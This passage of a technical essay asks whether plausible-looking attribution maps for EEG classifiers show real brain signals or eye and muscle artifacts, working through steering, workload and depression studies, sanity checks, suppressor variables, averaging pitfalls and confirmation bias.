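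Mental effort can tense the muscles of the head and neck. Tremmel, Herff and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Cognitive Workload in an Interactive Virtual Reality Environment Using EEG*, studied this with 15 people who did an n-back task in a virtual-reality headset, sorting coloured balls by hand. They measured power between 70 and 100 Hz, above the usual range of scalp EEG, as an indicator of muscle tension. This power tracked workload about as closely as the standard EEG bands. At one pair of frontal electrodes, it differed significantly between the easiest and hardest levels in 80% of participants.

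Tremmel and colleagues then used linear regression to remove from each lower band whatever varied with the high-frequency power. This reduced the accuracy of a classifier using theta, alpha and beta to separate the easiest level from the hardest from 81.1% to 73.6%. Chance was 50%, so about three quarters of the advantage over guessing remained. Muscle tension could account for more of the original advantage than the quarter that was lost, because a linear correction would miss any non-linear effect on the bands. It could also account for less, because the correction would remove any brain activity that rises and falls with muscle tension.

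Muscle tension that increases with task difficulty adds power, so it could contribute to the expected rise in theta but would work against the expected fall in alpha. The risk is greater for classifiers that rely on higher frequencies. *Characterisation of Cognitive Load Using Machine Learning Classifiers of Electroencephalogram Data* (Wang, Smythe and colleagues, 2023) classified the load of four simulated driving tasks in 20 people, with a best accuracy of 90.37%. The gamma and beta bands gave higher accuracy than alpha and theta. Fast brain activity could explain this, but so could muscle tension if some of the tasks made drivers tenser.

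Muscle activity is also an obvious alternative explanation in emotion recognition, because people express emotions with their faces. *A short review and primer on electromyography in human computer interaction* (2016) describes how electrodes over the cheek, the brow and the muscle around the eye can measure how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, even when the movement is too slight to see. The prefrontal and temporal channels that Xiong and colleagues matched to emotional brain regions are also close to face and jaw muscles.

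### Drowsiness and time on task

*Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, a study of physiological measures of cognitive load, reports that theta rises when people are sleepy or have been doing mental work for a long time, as well as when a task is difficult. Pušica and colleagues add that not everyone shows the increase with drowsiness. The same band can therefore support opposite conclusions. Yiu and colleagues read strong theta in their automated flights as a sign of drowsiness, but they could have read it as a sign of workload if it had been strongest during manual flight.

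The effect of fatigue on a classifier depends on the order of the conditions. Schroeder compared the first and last repetitions of each task and found that alpha consistently rose over time, especially in the n-back task, while theta rose in some datasets. If the hard blocks come last, fatigue can add theta to them and imitate the increase expected from workload. If the easy blocks come last, fatigue can raise their alpha, so that alpha appears to fall with difficulty. Even if the order varies across participants, a classifier trained separately for each person can use that person's order.

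Many workload classifiers may still detect workload. Pušica and colleagues cite six studies in which models trained on EEG classified workload more accurately than models trained on other bodily signals. But scalp electrodes also pick up signals from the eyes and muscles, so comparing sensors does not show how much of EEG's advantage comes from the brain.

### Asymmetry in a steering study

For steering, the main alternative explanation is gaze. The front of each eye is positively charged, so when both eyes turn right, the voltage rises on the right side of the forehead and falls on the left. For a small rotation of θ degrees, the change is roughly +kθ at AF8, an electrode on the right of the forehead, and −kθ at AF7, its counterpart on the left, where k depends on the person and the electrode. Looking left reverses both signs. The difference between the two electrodes is about 2kθ, so eye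 movements alone produce a left-right asymmetry whose sign gives the direction of gaze.

In *Driver-Intention Prediction with Deep Learning*, Alavi, Shah and colleagues (2026) found this pattern. They recruited ten students and analysed nine, because one did not finish. Each participant sat 1.5 metres from a television and watched a simulated drive from roughly the driver's position. The route had 92 segments, each a left turn, a right turn or a straight stretch, and participants went round it two to six times. They did not touch the steering wheel or pedals. The researchers told them to imagine controlling the car with their minds, without imagining any movement of the wheel.

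Alavi and colleagues trained a neural network to classify segments of 64-electrode recordings as left, right or straight. They deliberately left in blinks and muscle activity, expecting the network to ignore anything unimportant. But training does not discourage a network from using eye movements that predict the label.

The network was right for 83.7% of the validation windows, while always answering "straight" would have scored about 50%. The table shows its answers.

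| Actual segment | Answered straight | Answered left | Answered right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 395 | 56 | 24 |
| Left | 30 | 187 | 2 |
| Right | 35 | 7 | 209 |

Of 470 turns, the network mistook only nine for a turn in the opposite direction. In the other 145 errors, it confused turns with straight segments. Gaze could explain this, because left and right turns draw the eyes to opposite sides. A brain signal with a strong left-right difference would give the same result. Alavi and colleagues suggest that some participants concentrated only on the turns and struggled to imagine driving straight.

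The accuracy is also likely to be too high. Alavi and colleagues took two windows from each segment, at 1.36–3.32 and 1.46–3.42 seconds after it began, so the windows overlap by 95%. They shuffled the samples and used 70% for training and 30% for validation, but they do not report keeping both windows from a segment in the same set. If they shuffled the windows independently, about 70% of the validation windows had a near-copy in the training data. They also chose the best version of the network by its peak accuracy and reported results on the validation data. They state that they did not test the network on new participants or sessions.

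The timing of the windows bears on whether the classifier detected an intention to turn. Each window began more than a second after the car had entered the segment, when the turn was already on the screen. Windows from the first two seconds gave poor results. An intention could well exist in those first two seconds, since drivers could see the road a few seconds ahead, whereas the rotating view and the shift of gaze would develop as the turn went on. Alavi and colleagues did not find the delay surprising, because related studies had used similarly late windows.

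### What the published maps show

Alavi and colleagues map scalp activity in the three conditions. During turns, activity was strongest at the front of the head on the side of the turn. The average voltages at AF7 and AF8 had opposite polarity for left and right turns, as the eye-movement account predicts. Activity around the central sulcus, the groove behind the brain's main movement area, was strongest on straight segments.

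These are activity maps, not attributions. To make them, the researchers filtered the recordings, used ICA to remove blinks and muscle activity, and averaged the first three seconds of each kind of segment. The network received the recordings without this cleaning. The maps therefore show neither the network's input nor what the network used from it. If the asymmetry in the cleaned averages comes from leftover eye activity, it was probably stronger in the data the network received.

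Alavi and colleagues acknowledge that the maps probably capture eye movements, because participants looked right more often as the car turned right, and left more often as it turned left. They call eye activity "a fair contribution to the signal" and a means to the goal of steering a vehicle.

### Asymmetry in other studies of steering and gaze

EEG cleaned of all voltage from the eyes would still contain brain activity related to gaze. Izadkhah, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-aided examination of saccade preparation in human EEG signals*, asked 20 people to make quick eye movements to the left or right. A neural network predicted the direction with 70% accuracy from EEG recorded before the eyes moved. An attribution method highlighted frontal and central electrodes on the side opposite to the movement, which fits the way each half of the brain controls the other side. It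 also highlighted the electrodes FP2 and AF4, on the right of the forehead, for both directions.

Izadkhah and colleagues suggest that these two electrodes may reflect "cognitive motor planning". The electrodes are also close to the right eye, so they could be picking up muscle activity just before the movement. Even if the signal comes from the brain, a classifier in a steering experiment could be detecting a plan to look left, not an intention to steer left.

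The sight of the road can have the same effect. *Masked EEG Modeling for Driving Intention Prediction* (Zhou, Sia and colleagues, 2024) used recordings in which a virtual car drifted out of its lane at random and the driver steered it back. The windows covered the half-second before the driver began to steer, which avoids the arm movement. But a drift to the left calls for steering to the right, so the brain's response to seeing the drift also predicts the label.

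Zhou and colleagues found strong activity in central-frontal and parietal areas and considered it consistent with what those areas do. Two choices made that agreement more likely. They kept the 16 of 27 participants whose brain patterns were relatively consistent. They also examined only ICA components with at least a 70% probability of coming from the brain, so an eye component could hardly have appeared in the results.

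One possible test for reliance on artifacts is to clean the recordings and see whether accuracy falls. In *Mind2Drive*, Alosaimi, Alhamdan and colleagues (2026) recorded four people driving a small electric car on public roads and predicted turns from 16 electrodes, including two on the forehead. With almost no cleaning, the average score across four networks was 0.873, where 1 is perfect. After cleaning with ICA, it was 0.545.

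Alosaimi and colleagues suggest that the cleaning removed brain activity related to intention. It could equally have removed eye, muscle or movement signals that helped the networks. *A Proof-of-Concept Study of Weakly Supervised Labeling of Fine-Grained EEG Components* (2026) lists both as known reasons why removing artifacts can reduce accuracy. Neither explanation fits well here. Filtering alone, without ICA, gave 0.548, so nearly all of the loss occurred before any attempt to separate eye signals from brain activity.

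### When a correlated signal counts as an artifact

*Analysis of artifacts in EEG signals for building BCIs* (2020) reports that the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology defines an artifact as any voltage in the EEG that originates outside the brain. By this definition, eye movements are always artifacts, and the brain's response to a rotating picture never is. The definition doesn't help in judging a steering classifier, which might make good use of eye movements and be misled by the response to the picture.

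Machine-learning researchers tend to use a more practical test of whether a correlation is spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe how researchers go beyond a formal definition and consider a correlation's practical effects, such as whether it helps with the task and fits their wider goals. Alavi and colleagues apply this kind of test when they accept eye movements as a means of steering. The researchers who suspected eye activity in their workload classifier similarly ask why anyone should remove it if it helps. Tremmel and colleagues write that separating brain from muscle activity may be unnecessary if the result is effective.

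This is a reasonable position for some claims but not for others. The table applies it to steering.

| Claim | Status of eye movements | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier identifies which way the car on the screen is turning | Signal | Viewers look into the turn |
| It predicts where a driver wants to go | Signal, if gaze comes before the action | Drivers look where they will steer, despite mirrors, signs and pedestrians |
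| It detects the intention from brain activity | Artifact | It works when gaze gives no clue |
| It lets someone who cannot move their eyes steer | Artifact | It works without eye movements |

Alavi and colleagues say they classify intention from EEG, and their introduction mentions brain-computer interfaces for severely disabled people. Accepting eye movements as signal would support the first two claims in the table, but not the last two. The classifier would then also have to be compared with eye tracking, because if it relies mostly on gaze, a camera pointed at the driver's eyes might work as well without 64 electrodes and gel.

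What a plausible attribution map can contribute also depends on the claim. Researchers who claim only to predict the direction of a turn need to know whether people will keep looking where they intend to steer, and their attributions don't have to match neuroscience. To claim that a classifier detects the intention in the brain, they have to rule out signals from the eyes, and an asymmetry at AF7 and AF8 cannot do that.

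Feedback can also turn a useful signal into an artifact. Tremmel and colleagues warn that if a system responds to its own workload estimate, for instance by making a game easier, users may learn to tense their muscles to get that response, perhaps without noticing. Muscle tension would then indicate what the user wanted the system to do, rather than workload as it had during training.

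## Does an attribution show what the classifier uses?

The argument from plausible attributions assumes that the attribution is faithful. Some attribution methods clearly violate this assumption because they produce much the same map whatever the classifier has learned. Others describe the classifier's arithmetic correctly but still mislead readers about which signals drive its output.

### Randomization tests

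If an attribution map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in two ways. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down to the input, and compared the maps after each step with the originals. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorize its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones.

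The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which scores image regions using the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. Its maps did change in the label test, but they still highlighted parts of the image that would look sensible to a person. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any network, produces similar images.

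For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether they kept the signs of the scores when comparing maps. Without the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had scrambled several blocks of layers. With the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the shape of the input stays visible in the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this multiplication leads to similar maps whatever the network's weights are. They also found that the conclusions for images did not carry over directly to text.

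The same thing can happen with EEG. Suppose a network is untrained, so that its gradient gᵢ at channel i is random, unrelated to the voltage xᵢ and of the same typical size at every channel. Then

average of |xᵢgᵢ| = average of |xᵢ| × average of |gᵢ|

The last factor is the same for every channel, so the attribution map is a map of average voltage. For people resting with their eyes closed, its values would be high at the back of the head, where alpha is strong. A neuroscientist might well find that map plausible, even though the network has learned nothing. Rescaling every channel to the same spread before training removes most of this effect.

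### Disputes over the tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) write in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that some researchers came to treat the weight test as the only criterion for keeping or discarding an attribution method. Others had already questioned whether much can be inferred about a method from its failing the test.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and the trained network's map would still be correct. They designed tasks in which the correct map was known and should differ from a random network's. In one, half of the digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to detect which. In another, each image combined two photographs,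 such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked clearly different for the random one.

Binder and colleagues found problems in the weight test. Its usual measure of similarity is close to its minimum when two maps are unrelated, so an attribution method that produced pure noise would get a nearly perfect score. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to part of an image, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must give that part a low score before and after the scrambling. In their experiments, the researchers also covered up the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance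 propagation (LRP) did better than gradient-based methods by this measure, although guided backpropagation had done worse in the weight test.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes from this history that no such test can settle whether a method is valid regardless of the task. That seems right, because a failure is a warning about one method applied to one network and one task. A pass rules out only the crudest fault, a map that doesn't depend on the network. A map can depend heavily on the network's weights and still point to the wrong features.

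In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied networks that remove artifacts from EEG recordings rather than classify them. They scored how reliably one can explain each network's behaviour, using measures such as whether the attribution coincides in time with the artifact and whether it stays stable under small disturbances. When they gave one network random weights, its signal quality score fell by 0.37 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset, but its explanation score rose slightly. They reason that the explanation score describes a network's behaviour, good or bad. A high explanation score is therefore no evidence that a network has learned its task.

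### A high score for a channel with no information

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and others used a two-input linear classifier to show that even knowing the exact weights can mislead. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how the common attribution methods behave on the same example.

In EEG terms, let z be +1 for high workload and −1 for low, and let η be voltage from blinks that have nothing to do with workload. A frontal channel records both, and a channel next to the eye records only the blinks:

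x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The output of a linear classifier is then

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁z + (w₁ + w₂)η

The blinks cancel if w₂ = −w₁. Weights of +1 and −1 give f = z, which is right every time. The eye channel is therefore a suppressor variable. If η is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the best classifier using only the frontal channel is right 63% of the time, and one using only the eye channel is right 50% of the time.

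If we treat the channels as independent, as much attribution software does, the Shapley values are z + η for the frontal channel and −η for the eye channel. Their root mean squares are √10 (about 3.2) and 3, so the eye channel scores almost as high as the frontal one. A neuroscientist who saw this map would probably conclude that the classifier relies on blinks, although it has learned to subtract them. Removing the eye channel would seem to confirm that conclusion, since accuracy would fall from 100% to 63%.

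In real recordings, the two channels share only part of their noise. Let the noise have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Wilming and colleagues show that the best weights then satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

If the noise in the two channels has a correlation of 0.8 and the frontal channel has three times as much noise, the eye channel's weight is 2.4 times as large as the frontal channel's. The eye channel gets zero weight only if the noise in the two channels is uncorrelated. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same weakness experimentally in many popular methods.

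Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list the methods that can give suppressors a non-zero score, including the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, SHAP, and tests that remove or shuffle a feature. They conclude that experts cannot straightforwardly use such attributions to approve or reject a classifier. They propose that an attribution should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label.

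Their proposal changes the meaning of importance. The classifier uses the eye channel in its calculation, so a high score for that channel is accurate. But blinks have no effect on the output, because their contributions through the two channels cancel. Researchers who ask whether a classifier uses an artifact usually want to know whether the blinks affect its output, but the map shows whether the classifier uses the channel.

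For linear models, a simple correction is to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the example, z + η has a covariance of 1 with the output z, and η has a covariance of 0, so the suppressor disappears from the map.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the correction to non-linear models. In the paper's example, the features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Its gradient for x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely zero, although x₃ contains only noise. The method approximates the classifier near one input with a linear model, then takes the covariance of each feature with that model's output, giving most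 weight to training examples similar to the input. The score for x₃ then drops to zero. The method outperformed its competitors on synthetic images with known correct attributions, but it needs enough training data similar to the input.

The correction can mislead anyone looking for artifacts, because a channel the classifier does not use also gets a high covariance if it happens to vary with the output. A corrected map shows which channels contain the signal that the output follows, so frontal theta could appear on it even if the classifier had given theta a weight of zero.

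### When a brain signal and an artifact share the credit

Suppressors can make a sound classifier look suspicious. A classifier that relies on an artifact can also look sound if a brain signal predicts the label equally well. Let x₁ be frontal theta and x₂ a measure of blinking, both scaled so that in the training data each equals z. Then

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)z

Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same outputs on the training data, so accuracy on those data cannot determine how much the classifier should rely on each feature. The split then depends on the training penalty, a term that discourages large weights. A ridge penalty, which minimizes the sum of the squared weights, gives each feature a weight of ½. A lasso penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for every split between the two features, so the result depends on details of the software.

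The scale of the features matters too. If blinks are recorded at twice the scale, so that x₂ = 2z, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The ridge penalty then gives w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, so theta contributes 20% of the output and blinks 80%. With the lasso penalty, blinks contribute all of it. In general, a ridge penalty divides the output among perfectly correlated features in proportion to the square of their scale.

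Now suppose that the blinks appear in three frontal channels, each of size 1, and that theta is one feature of size 1.2. The squared sizes are 1.44 for theta and 1 for each blink channel, so theta's share is 1.44/4.44, or 32%, and each blink channel's is 23%. Theta ranks first on the attribution map, and a researcher could truthfully report that it is the most important feature. Yet the blinks together supply 68% of the output. In a new group of people whose blinking is unrelated to workload, the blinks would determine the classification whenever they and theta pointed to different classes, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

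The attribution method can divide the credit in another way. The table compares three classifiers that give identical outputs on the training data. The scores are for a high-workload window, in which theta and blinks both equal 1. The baseline for each is its average, zero. Each cell shows the score for theta first.

| Classifier | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley, features treated as independent | Shapley, features keep their usual relation |
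|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only blinks: f = x₂ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Averages both: f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Needs only one: f = x₁ + x₂, capped at ±1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The classifier in the top row ignores theta. The Shapley values in the last column still give theta half the credit, because the blinks, and therefore the classifier's output, can be inferred from theta. In the bottom row, occlusion gives both features a score of zero. Either one is enough to produce the full output, so removing only the artifact or only theta has no effect.

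Real features are never perfect copies of one another, so training data do favour some weights over others. But when two features are strongly correlated, the data may favour those weights only slightly, and the penalty still strongly influences which weights the classifier learns. A plausible feature at the top of the ranking therefore doesn't show how much the classifier relies on an artifact ranked lower.

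### What averaging hides

Researchers rarely publish the attribution for every window. They average the attributions over windows and people, often after discarding the signs, and show the features with the highest scores. Each of these steps can hide an artifact.

Suppose a workload classifier is right 60% of the time from theta alone, but 20% of the windows contain an eye movement that reveals the answer, and the classifier is always right on those. These figures and the ones below are invented.

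| | Share of windows | Size of theta's score | Size of the eye channel's score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eye movement | 80% | 0.5 | 0 | 60% |
| Eye movement | 20% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 68% |

Theta has a higher average attribution than the eye channel. But 10 of the 18 percentage points by which the classifier beats guessing come from the one-fifth of windows that contain an eye movement. Averaging the attributions separately for windows with and without eye movements would reveal this.

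In a steering task, eye movements to the right might raise the output and those to the left might lower it by the same amount. The average signed attribution would then be zero. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids this cancellation but discards the direction of each effect. It also makes attributions from a network with random weights look more like those from a trained one, as it did for the bird in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment.

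A list of top features favours signals that are concentrated in a few features. Suppose 128 features include five theta and alpha features with 6% of the total attribution each, and 20 features that pick up muscle tension with 2% each. A chart of the top five would show only the theta and alpha features, which total 30%, and omit the muscle features, which total 40%. Because an artifact usually spreads over many channels, it helps to sum the scores of all the channels it affects before ranking.

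### How far methods agree on one EEG model

If several attribution methods gave the same map for one classifier, we might worry less about the choice of method. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, tested whether they do, using EEG from 70 patients with depression and 70 healthy people. They trained a neural network on two-second windows from 19 channels, with no person's windows in both the training and test data. It classified 91% of the people correctly.

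They applied DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks), integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and permutation, which shuffles one channel at a time and measures the effect on the output. For each method, they averaged the absolute values over time, people and training runs, then ranked the channels. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of channel pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

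| Methods compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order, of 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 | About 6 |
| Integrated gradients and permutation | 0.89 | About 9 |
| Grad-CAM and permutation | 0.87 | About 11 |
| DeepSHAP and each of the others | 0.36 to 0.44 | About 48 to 55 |

The highest agreement, a tau of 0.93 between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, is less impressive than it looks. Grad-CAM cannot locate individual electrodes precisely in this network, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with gradient times input, which is closely related to integrated gradients. If the Grad-CAM ranking of channels came from that calculation, such a high tau is unsurprising. The agreement with permutation is more informative because permutation does not use gradients.

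The disagreement with DeepSHAP is harder to interpret. It may come from the method's mathematics or from the 40 training windows used as its baseline in each run. A difference in samples may also have contributed, since Šarčević and Frid describe computing integrated gradients only for correctly classified windows and do not mention that restriction for DeepSHAP. The comparison does not show which ranking is closer to what the network does. Chaszczewicz reports the general objection that judging methods by their agreement assumes one of them is already nearly right.

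Šarčević and Frid also combined the five rankings. T6 and O2, at the right side and back of the head, ranked highest, followed by F4, Fz and T4, at the right front, the frontal midline and the right temple. They consider this broadly consistent with earlier findings on depression but warn against treating it as proof of a biomarker. The combined ranking is also based on averages. The maps showing which moments within a window mattered were unstable across people and training runs, so they set them aside and concentrated on the averages. That was reasonable for comparing channels, but a brief event such as a blink would be easiest to recognize in the maps they set aside.

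### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer some basic questions about a model. The theorems apply to methods that satisfy completeness and are linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

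The questions concern what happens near one particular input. For example, would the output change if the signal in the eye channel were slightly stronger? Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test with two possible verdicts, and measure how often a researcher who sees only the attribution reaches the right one. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the probability of finding none where there is none, each for the least favourable model. The main theorem states that

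sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A researcher who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would achieve a total of exactly 1.

One feature is enough to see why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 1, completeness forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. Consider two models:

- Model A rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and is flat from there on. Its score is 1, but a small change in x at the input has no effect.
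- Model B falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then climbs back to 0 at x = 1. Its score is 0, but at the input the output changes by twice as much as x.

A feature can therefore score high even if small changes to it don't affect the output, or score zero even if they do. The proof constructs such pairs for any behaviour a researcher wants to distinguish. It assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to contain them, as neural networks usually are, and that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question.

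These worst-case results show that an attribution alone comes with no guarantee, but not how often it misleads for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues examined that separately by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both for predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and for detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. None of the datasets was EEG, and each image feature was a single pixel, so the results do not show how well SHAP would work on, say, theta power at 19 electrodes.

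The theorems still allow some uses of attributions. For a linear model, all the methods tested recover the model's behaviour exactly. In any smooth model, the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. A complete attribution still divides the difference between the output and the baseline output among the features, as it was designed to do. In the one-feature example, Model A's score of 1 correctly gives the increase in its output over the baseline. But a score near zero for the eye channel does not show that the classifier would give the same answer if the eyes moved differently, though many readers infer this.

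To find out whether a classifier uses a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and rerunning the model many times. They calculate that if the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence on any of ten features with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing each of the 51,200 values in a four-second EEG window separately is infeasible. But a researcher who suspects that the classifier uses blinks only needs to add a typical blink to the recording, vary its size and see whether the output changes.

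## How does confirmation bias enter the reading of attributions?

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour their existing beliefs. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson considers it a largely unintentional part of everyday reasoning, according to *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis. Researchers who expect frontal theta and parietal alpha can therefore, without meaning to mislead anyone, arrive at a map that shows both. Their expectations can affect how they compute the map, which earlier findings they compare it with, and how long they keep looking for faults.

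### Choices in making a map

Several attribution methods are usually defensible, and they can score the same classifier's inputs differently. Ma and Wang applied six methods to the model EEGMamba, using recordings of healthy people, for whom they expected high scores towards the back of the head. The top five channels from integrated gradients were all on the forehead or at the sides, while three of the top five from occlusion (O1, O2 and Pz) were towards the back. A researcher who wanted to see the expected pattern would have chosen occlusion.

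Ma and Wang also recommended occlusion, but for a sound reason. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.911 with their masking test, compared with 0.532 for integrated gradients. Choosing a method by its test score protects against bias if researchers do it every time, because the choice doesn't depend on whether the map looks right. For EEGMamba on clinical recordings, however, they recommended LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simpler model, even though occlusion had the higher correlation for both normal recordings (0.991 against 0.976) and abnormal ones (0.900 against 0.738). They also used a second measure of faithfulness, which may explain the choice.

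Band limits also differ between studies. Pušica and colleagues give theta as 4–7 Hz and alpha as 8–12 Hz, while Ma and Wang use 4–8 and 8–13 Hz. A classifier that relies on activity at 7.5 Hz therefore uses theta by Ma and Wang's limits, but neither band by Pušica and colleagues' limits. The baseline can reverse the sign of alpha's score, as in the worked example. Software defaults can remove the sign, because common tools, including the SHAP package, rank features by their average absolute score (*Summarize with Caution*, 2022).

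Researchers also choose whose recordings to show. Ma and Wang's comparison of methods on clinical recordings appears to use one normal and one abnormal subject from a collection of 2,993 sessions.

A few such choices can remove most of a map's value as evidence. Suppose any one analysis gives a plausible map for 90% of sound classifiers and 30% of artifact-driven ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If a researcher tries four independent analyses and presents the most plausible map, an artifact-driven classifier will have at least one plausible map 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). A sound classifier will almost always have one, so the ratio falls to about 1.3. Analyses of the same classifier are correlated, so the ratio would actually fall less. Stopping at the first plausible map has the same effect as running all four and choosing the best.

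### How much the expected pattern excludes

Suppose a researcher ranks five bands (delta, theta, alpha, beta and gamma) by attribution and reports the top two. If the ranking were random, all ten possible pairs would be equally likely. Only three pairs contain neither alpha nor theta (delta with beta, delta with gamma, and beta with gamma), so the chance that at least one of alpha and theta appears in the top two is 70%. The chance that both appear is 10%, because only one pair contains both.

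| What the researcher accepts as a match | Chance under a random ranking |
|---|---|
| Alpha, theta or beta in the top two | 90% |
| Alpha or theta in the top two | 70% |
| Theta in first place | 20% |
| Both alpha and theta in the top two | 10% |
| Both, each with the expected sign | 2.5% |
| Both, each with the expected sign and in the expected region | 0.1% |

The last two rows assume that both signs are equally likely and that each band is strongest in one of five regions, chosen at random. A researcher could defend even the top row, because Pušica and colleagues report that the ratio of beta to alpha power also follows task load in many tasks.

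Artifacts do not produce random band rankings, though. If a classifier relied on blinks, its attributions would probably rank delta and theta highest, and so would nearly always meet the 70% criterion. They would fail the stricter one, which requires both alpha and theta.

The same arithmetic applies to channels. For patients with depression, Ma and Wang marked six of the 19 channels as clinically relevant, all frontal. Integrated gradients ranked three of the six among CBraMod's top five channels. Five channels chosen at random would include at least three of the six 15% of the time, and at least one 89% of the time. For the healthy group, Ma and Wang marked O1, O2 and Pz, and the top five included all three, which would happen by chance only 1% of the time.

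The result for the healthy group is a much better match, but it depends on which list of expected channels is used. Ma and Wang expected strong alpha at the back of the head in both the healthy group and normal clinical recordings, yet for the clinical recordings they marked O1, O2, P3 and P4. By that list, the healthy group's top five contains two of the four expected channels, and a random choice would do at least as well 27% of the time. Neighbouring channels record overlapping signals and tend to rank together, so the true chance of several matches is probably higher than these figures.

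### Findings to match many maps

Researchers can choose from many findings on workload to cite. Besides the fall in alpha during visual search, Pušica and colleagues describe more frontal theta during memory tasks, arithmetic and task switching. They also note that band power cannot reliably distinguish intermediate levels of workload.

A small experiment by Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation*, shows how much the location of an effect can vary. Four men did two spatial memory tasks and two arithmetic tasks, and rated their workload after each. The researchers divided both theta power and the ratings into three levels and measured how well they agreed. Agreement was perfect at most electrodes in the harder memory task and substantial at five electrodes, including Fz, in the easier one. In each arithmetic task, agreement reached a substantial level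 at only one electrode, which was P4 (on the right, towards the back) in the easier task and Oz (at the back of the head) in the harder one.

Chance could explain much of this. With four people, even if theta and the ratings are unrelated, they will fall in the same order one time in 24. Across roughly 30 channels and four tasks, we should expect about five perfect rank correlations by chance. Yim and colleagues found four, one of them for an average of two electrodes. They reasonably conclude that the relation between theta and reported workload may hold only for particular tasks and regions. A less careful researcher could cite the harder memory task to support a high theta score almost anywhere on the scalp.

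Earlier findings may also come from the same recordings that the classifier learned from. Ma and Wang support their reading of the healthy group's map with an earlier analysis of the same depression dataset, and treat agreement with the main findings from that dataset as validation. If the patients in the dataset had tenser muscles than the healthy people, that difference would also have been in the data used for the earlier analysis.

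### Stopping the search for faults

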